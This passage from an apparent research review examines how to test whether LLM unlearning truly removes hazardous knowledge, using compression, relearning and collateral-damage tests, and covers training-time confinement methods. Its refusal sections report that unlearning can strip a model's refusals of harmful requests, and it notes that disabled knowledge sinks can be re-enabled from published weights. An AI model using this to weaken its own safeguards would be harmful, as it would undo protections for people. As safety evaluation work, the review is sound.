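| Gradient ascent in three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
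| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Some knowledge returned after gradient ascent, but none did after NPO or SimNPO. The outcome also depends on the model and subject. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy on cybersecurity questions rebounded by 13.3 points after SimNPO, the largest increase in the study.

Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, uses an attribution score to choose ten MLP layers, trains only those while protecting the weights that matter most for retained text, and then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Accuracy fell by a further four points after compression, which they interpret as compression amplifying the forgetting. But without a compressed copy of the original model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this drop compression would have caused anyway. At 39%, accuracy was also still well above chance.

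When MANSU trained the same number of randomly chosen layers, its changes still survived compression, but accuracy on the hazardous questions was higher, at 50.0%, and MMLU accuracy was lower, at 47.0%. The choice of layers seems to have helped, though the comparison tested only one random set.

Sadhu and colleagues also recompute the attribution scores after unlearning to see whether the connections behind the original answers have collapsed. On this measure, 0 means no change and about 1 means that the original pattern is gone. MANSU scored 1.143, but the measure is biased towards it because the same attribution method chose the layers to train. SimNPO scored higher, at 1.433, after its MMLU accuracy had dropped almost to chance, so a high score can come from general damage to the model.

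A rebound after compression shows that the model still held the knowledge, provided its general ability has not also improved. If there is no rebound, the changes survived rounding, but they may bypass the knowledge without removing it.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the forgotten content returns. It is the most demanding of the four tests because further training can restore access to knowledge that no ordinary prompt would elicit, and because testers do not need to know where the knowledge is.

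How to interpret a failed relearning test depends on the training data. On part of the TOFU benchmark, *BLADE* (2026) reports a forget score of 0.010, compared with 1.230 for NPO, where lower is better. Yet the forgotten knowledge came back when the researchers trained the model on the forget set. This training supplies the answers, so the model may simply have learned them again. Such a result is weak evidence that the knowledge had remained, unless a model that never knew the answers learns them more slowly.

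*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) avoids this by keeping the tested facts out of the extra training and giving a retrained model the same training. An unlearned model fails if it recovers facts that the retrained model does not. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also trains on separate facts and checks whether the model recovers any that the training did not supply. Models unlearned with the paper's own method recovered little beyond the supplied facts, but another method designed to resist relearning failed the test.

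Training an unlearned model on an unrelated subject gives the clearest evidence of whether the knowledge is gone, because the training data does not contain the missing answers. A small project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, trained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, then tested them on the biology questions in WMDP. The original model scored 73.2%. The table shows results for three of the six unlearned versions.

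| Unlearning method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

RMU had evidently suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it. For GradDiff, general ability rose more than the biology score did, so the model may just have recovered from damage.

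Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate recovery. In a related test, the researcher blocked a direction in the activations of two RMU-type models and read samples of the changed answers. The model's explanation supported the correct choice in only 40% of the samples for one model and 47% for the other. Some of the remaining explanations were incoherent or contradicted the choice. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its higher score is weak evidence of usable knowledge.

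Unrelated training does not always restore the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few examples from the forgotten topic or a related one brought it back in full, while unrelated examples did not. The two studies used different unlearned models and training data, so a model that passes the test with one dataset may still fail with another.

A model may also regain little knowledge through relearning even though unlearning failed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on average across biology and cybersecurity, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had little to relearn. Testers therefore need to check that unlearning made the model forget something and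 that the model still works.

Relearning tests also brought back much of the harmful output that pruning had removed and some of the personal details in Boglioni and colleagues' models. Passing such a test shows only that the knowledge did not return with that data and amount of training. The best available result is that the unlearned model relearns the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it, but that comparison model rarely exists for negative responses.

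### Damage to everything else

A model can pass all these tests and still be worse after unlearning. General benchmarks such as MMLU are a necessary check, but they cover so many subjects that they can miss damage to knowledge closely related to what was removed. After unlearning with MANSU, the MMLU score fell by three points, while accuracy on the questions set aside to measure retained knowledge fell from 76.3% to 52.3%.

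Ghosal and colleagues unlearned single Wikipedia articles to test whether the model kept related knowledge. With both gradient ascent and NPO, the model lost facts from similar articles about as quickly as facts found only in the target article. Someone removing instructions for making a pathogen should therefore test the model on ordinary questions about microbiology and medicine as well as on unrelated subjects.

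Refusals need separate tests, because unlearning meant to make a model safer can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. In the project on knowledge recovery, the original Llama model refused 98% of such requests, but one version that had unlearned hazardous biology refused none.

Mushtaq and colleagues used unlearning to remove refusals in one area and found that refusals fell in others too. They call this spread emergent misalignment, although they measured refusal rates, not unprompted bad advice. After Qwen2.5 7B unlearned its refusals on general safety, its refusal rate fell from 93% to 13% on cybersecurity and from 100% to 62% on bias, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5%, which was a useful change.

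Unlearning refusals in one area affected other areas unevenly. In Mistral 7B, unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered refusals on general safety from 94% to 64%, but on bias only from 96.5% to 94.5%. Mushtaq and colleagues found that areas tended to affect each other more when their prompts had similar representations in an early layer. Measuring this similarity before unlearning could help a developer decide which areas to test and include in the retain set.

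### Confining knowledge during training

If an unlearned model keeps failing these tests, a developer could plan for removal before training the next one. The developer then wouldn't have to search for where the knowledge is stored, because they would have decided in advance where to put it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, as Wybitul and colleagues did for biology. Text labelled as being on this subject can change only the reserved weights, while unlabelled text trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

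One problem is that labels are never complete. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the rest of the model had learned only about as much Spanish from this text as it would from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. Once the model has learned to store Spanish from labelled text in the reserved weights, it seems to store most of what it learns from unlabelled Spanish there too. The leakage into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

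They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. It then needed 350 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model on biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and several related subjects. A model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed only 50. Part of the first model's resistance to relearning could come from it being slightly worse in general, since in the later steps it relearned at about the same rate as a comparably weak model trained without biology articles.

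The method's overhead was equivalent to about 5% or 6% more computing power. Developers must also choose the subject and label enough text before training. The method cannot stop a user from supplying the dangerous information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues have not yet shown that it works in large models or against specific dangerous abilities.

Ghosal and colleagues' Natively Unlearnable LLMs (NULLs) can remove much smaller units. Their Wikipedia model has about a billion weights and treats each of about six million articles as a separate source. Every MLP layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and 8,000 others, called sinks. Each article uses 100 of the sinks in each layer. A random number generator uses the article's title to pick them, so the model doesn't need a stored list of which sinks belong to which article.

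The shared neurons are trained on every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing what they learn about a fact that appears only once. An article's sinks get much less interference and learn the fact first. The loss on that fact then falls, which leaves little training signal for the shared neurons to learn it. Facts that appear in many articles still end up in the shared neurons.

To unlearn an article, the developer turns off the article's sinks. Facts found only in that article then became about as unlikely as in a model retrained without it, while the model kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books from a second model. With the sinks off, it relearned the books at almost the same rate as a model that had never seen them, whereas further training reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps. On four general benchmarks,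 NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%.

But switching off the sinks leaves their weights in place. Anyone who has the model and knows the article's title could switch them on again, so a developer who publishes the weights would need to set those sinks to zero. This would also affect other articles that share them. With 100 sinks per article out of 8,000, deleting one article's sinks would remove an average of 1.25 of the 100 that any other article uses in each layer. The loss is minor for one deletion but would add up over thousands.

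NULLs also requires developers to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues have not worked out how to handle requests that don't match the boundaries between sources, or how to keep the sources separate during later alignment training. Both methods suit harmful knowledge that comes from recognisable texts. They help much less with a mistake like the race track, because no one could have labelled its source before the model made the mistake.
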